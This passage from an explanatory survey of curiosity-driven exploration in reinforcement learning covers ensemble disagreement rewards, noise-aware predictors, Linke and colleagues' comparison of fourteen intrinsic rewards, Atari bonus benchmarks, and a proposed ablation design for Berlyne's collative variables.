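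Measuring learning progress by region still fails in at least three situations. If one region contains both the leaf and the wall, the original problem returns. If a skill has prerequisites that the robot hasn't mastered, its errors don't fall at first, and the robot may abandon the skill before it can make any progress. If the world keeps changing and the robot only just keeps up, its errors stay level and its reward is zero, even though it is learning all the time.

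### Disagreement among several models

The other main repair is to train several predictive models and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, borrowed the idea from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it will learn from. With $K$ models, where $\hat{x}_k$ is the prediction of the $k$th model and $\bar{x}$ their average, the reward is the variance of the predictions:

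$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{x}_k - \bar{x} \rVert^2$$

The models start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions for unfamiliar situations differ. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) explains that these predictions become similar once the data include those situations. The table gives an example with five models.

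| Situation | Predictions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A room the agent has never entered | 0.2, 0.9, −0.5, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.26 |
| The same room after many visits | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| A television that shows +1 or −1, after many visits | 0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01, −0.02 | 0.0002 |

Each model is still wrong about the television by about 1 every time, but all five have learned the same average, so the agent gets almost no reward. If the reward were prediction error, the agent would get far more from the television than from the familiar room.

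Another advantage is that the agent can compute disagreement before it acts, because disagreement requires only the predictions. Prediction error and learning progress also require the outcome. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the agent's policy directly towards higher disagreement, without the trial and error of reinforcement learning. A real robot trained this way learned from scratch to interact with objects. They also tested the method on Atari games with added randomness and in simulated worlds. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, the agent practises exploring inside its own learned model, without extra experience of the environment.

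Training five full models takes about five times as much computation as training one. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* limits the computation by training one large model of the world and a set of small models that each predict one step ahead from the large model's summary.

Disagreement among models falls only gradually when they are trained on noise. If each model averages its own sample of $n$ television pictures, the variance among the models is about $1/n$, so the reward is still 0.1 after ten pictures. If each model instead keeps moving a tenth of the way towards every new picture, and the models see the pictures in different orders, the variance never drops below about 0.05. That is a fifth of the reward for the new room, but an agent can collect it forever.

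The models can also agree and be wrong. They usually share an architecture and often the same features, so they may all make the same mistake about a place the agent has never visited, and the agent would then have no reason to go there. Comparing only their average predictions can also hide differences between the models. If one model is sure that the outcome is 0 and another expects +1 or −1 with equal probability, both predict 0 on average and the measured disagreement is zero. Disagreement's resistance to noise doesn't make it the best reward in general, since Dean and colleagues' matching reward beat it in most of their Atari games.

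An alternative that needs less computation uses a single model that estimates how much of its error is due to noise (aleatoric uncertainty) and discounts that part. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tests such an agent in a grid world of several rooms, where one action turns on a noisy television. Without the television, this agent and one rewarded for plain prediction error both visited more states than an agent without curiosity. When the television was added, the prediction-error agent explored far less, while the noise-aware agent was almost unaffected. The researchers tuned the settings to perform well overall with and without the television, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with other kinds of noise.

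### Fourteen rewards on the simplest learners

In a large environment, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the reward, the predictive model or the algorithm that chooses actions. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares 14 rewards in an environment with only one state. Each action produces a number, and each action has its own small learner that predicts that number. After every new number, the learner moves its prediction part of the way towards it. The agent's only task is to make all the predictions accurate, and it can take only one action at a time.

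The first experiment gave the agent four actions. One always returned the same number, two returned random numbers around zero, and one returned a number that drifted slowly. A sensible agent tries all four, soon drops the constant one, drops the two random ones once it has learned their average, and then spends most of its time on the drifting one. The experiments together covered over 50,000 combinations of rewards and settings, with 200 runs for each.

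With ordinary learners, several rewards led the agent to the noise, including squared error, Bayesian surprise and weight change, which is how far a learner moves its prediction. If a learner always moves its prediction a tenth of the way toward each number it observes, its prediction for a noisy number moves by about 0.08 on average at each visit. Its prediction for the drifting number moves by only about 0.06 when the agent visits that number at every step. Weight change therefore gives the agent more reward for visiting the noise.

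Linke and colleagues then let each learner adjust its own step size. A learner takes larger steps when its errors keep the same sign, as they do for a drifting number, and smaller ones when the sign keeps changing. If the step size falls to a hundredth for the noise and rises to a half for the drifting number, the movements become about 0.008 and 0.15, so the drifting number now produces the larger one. Prediction errors were about half as large as before, and weight change became the best reward. The table gives the total error over the experiment for five of the rewards, each with its best settings.

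| Reward | What it measures | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | How far the prediction moved | 0.108 |
| Unexpected demon error | Recent average error, relative to its usual spread | 0.109 |
| Uncertainty change | Change in the variance of the predictions | 0.110 |
| Error derivative | Change in average error between two periods | 0.124 |
| Squared error | Size of the latest error | 0.292 |

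The error derivative, a form of learning progress, did no better than dividing time about equally among the four numbers. With ordinary learners, it produced the right behaviour in only one of twelve settings, where it averaged about 1,000 errors at a time. It also worked better when the learners were slow, because their errors fell over a longer period, but then the predictions were worse. With self-adjusting learners, no setting worked. The version tested takes the absolute value of the change in error, so it also counts random fluctuations as progress.

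For this kind of learner, weight change equals the reward in Schmidhuber's before-and-after version, because moving the weight a tenth of the way towards an outcome reduces the error on that outcome by the same distance. The experiment therefore supports one form of learning progress and counts against another. Linke and colleagues conclude that the learner itself should deal with noise, which allows the reward to be simple.

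The results held up fairly well with a second algorithm for choosing actions, except that learning progress no longer worked even with ordinary learners. The environment has no corridors or hidden rooms, so it tests whether an agent can recognise what is worth learning, not whether it can find it. The experiments did not include count-based rewards because in this environment they would only make the agent try every action equally often.

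### Atari bonuses on equal terms

New exploration methods often combined a new reward with a stronger agent or a longer training run, so it was hard to tell which had raised the score. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, compared the rewards on equal terms by adding each to the same agent, Rainbow. The baseline was $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, which usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one.

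*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, an earlier version of the study, reports five runs of 200 million frames for each agent, with the reward settings tuned on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In that game the baseline did poorly, while pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points and the other methods consistently reached 2,500. But on five of six hard exploration games the bonuses did no better than the baseline, and in *Gravitar* the baseline did much better. On the easier games, random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched the baseline, and pseudo-counts did worse than it in every game except *Seaquest*.

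The later version extends the comparison to the whole set of Atari games. The methods that did best on *Montezuma's Revenge* often fell behind the baseline on easy games, even after Taïga and colleagues tuned them for those games. Extending training to a billion frames did not help any of the methods on the hard games. The researchers suspect that much of the recent progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* came from better agents rather than better exploration.

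That conclusion holds for a bonus added to a standard agent, but not for every use of curiosity. The earlier study's version of random network distillation left out techniques from the original paper that strongly affect the method's score. Mhammedi and Cohan's search also shows that the same novelty signal can help in *Montezuma's Revenge* without changing the task's reward.

### A sound test

A test of Berlyne's variables should change the intrinsic reward and nothing else. One workable design has six steps:

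1. **Fix the agent.** Every version uses the same learning algorithm, network size and amount of experience.
2. **Choose the versions.** One has no curiosity, four have a single variable each (novelty, change, surprisingness or incongruity), one has all four, and four have all but one. This makes ten versions, while every possible combination would take sixteen.
3. **Tune fairly.** Each version gets the same number of attempts to find a good weight, on practice tasks that are not part of the final test.
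4. **Vary the tasks.** Some have sparse rewards and some frequent ones, and each comes with and without a source of noise.
5. **Repeat.** Each version runs with at least five random seeds, and preferably ten. A seed fixes the random starting weights and the random events of a run.
6. **Record more than the score.** The log should also include the number of different states visited and the intrinsic reward before rescaling.

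With ten seeds, this takes 200 runs per task. Dropping the versions that leave one variable out would save runs, but the tester could no longer tell whether two variables are redundant. If novelty and surprisingness each help on their own, and removing either from the full set makes no difference, the agent needs only one of them.

Testing with several random seeds matters because exploration tends to either succeed or fail completely. A version that finds the goal in half of its runs has a one in eight chance of finding it in three runs out of three, which would make it look perfect. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* shows every training curve for *Montezuma's Revenge* because the score rises in large jumps that an average hides.

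Two more baselines are easy to add. One gives the agent a constant reward for every step, which shows how much of the improvement comes from staying alive longer, as in *Breakout*. The other gives the agent the real curiosity scores in shuffled order, which shows whether it matters which events get the high scores. If the agent does as well with shuffled scores, the measure contributes only extra randomness.

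The tasks must also let the variables vary independently. An agent that measures incongruity between sight and sound has nothing to measure in a maze without sound. The panel of lights and tones used earlier is a better model, because its events make the four scores differ from one another. An environment for agents would need events that do the same, some of which lead to the goal.

### Whether anyone has tested the variables separately

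Wu wrote in 2015 that no one had studied how the collative variables affect the level of stimulation, "individually or collectively". Several studies have since partly filled this gap, usually without using Berlyne's terms. Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested change and an episodic count separately and together, and Dean and colleagues tested incongruity and surprisingness in the same way. Neither study tested all four variables.

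Comparisons are also rare beyond Berlyne's variables. Ady (2023), in *Specific Machine Curiosity*, criticizes researchers for rarely comparing curiosity algorithms with one another, and offers a family of small test environments called Curiosity Bandits for doing so. One of them is the single-state environment that Linke's group used. Ady also builds an agent closer to Berlyne's specific exploration, with properties that most curious agents lack, such as aiming at something it cannot yet point to and losing its curiosity once it has found the answer. Ady then removes properties in turn to see what each contributes, a kind of test that the collative variables still need.

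Studies of people have come closer to a controlled comparison, as in the 2025 maze study by Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues. But such a study shows which reward makes an agent behave like a person, which may not be the reward that makes it learn fastest. Recent work on language models mostly rewards some kind of novelty, so it doesn't compare the variables either.

Testing could start with Wu and Miao's classifier, C-ELM, which would need little computation because its data sets are small. A tester could switch off one variable at a time and repeat each run with different random splits of the data.
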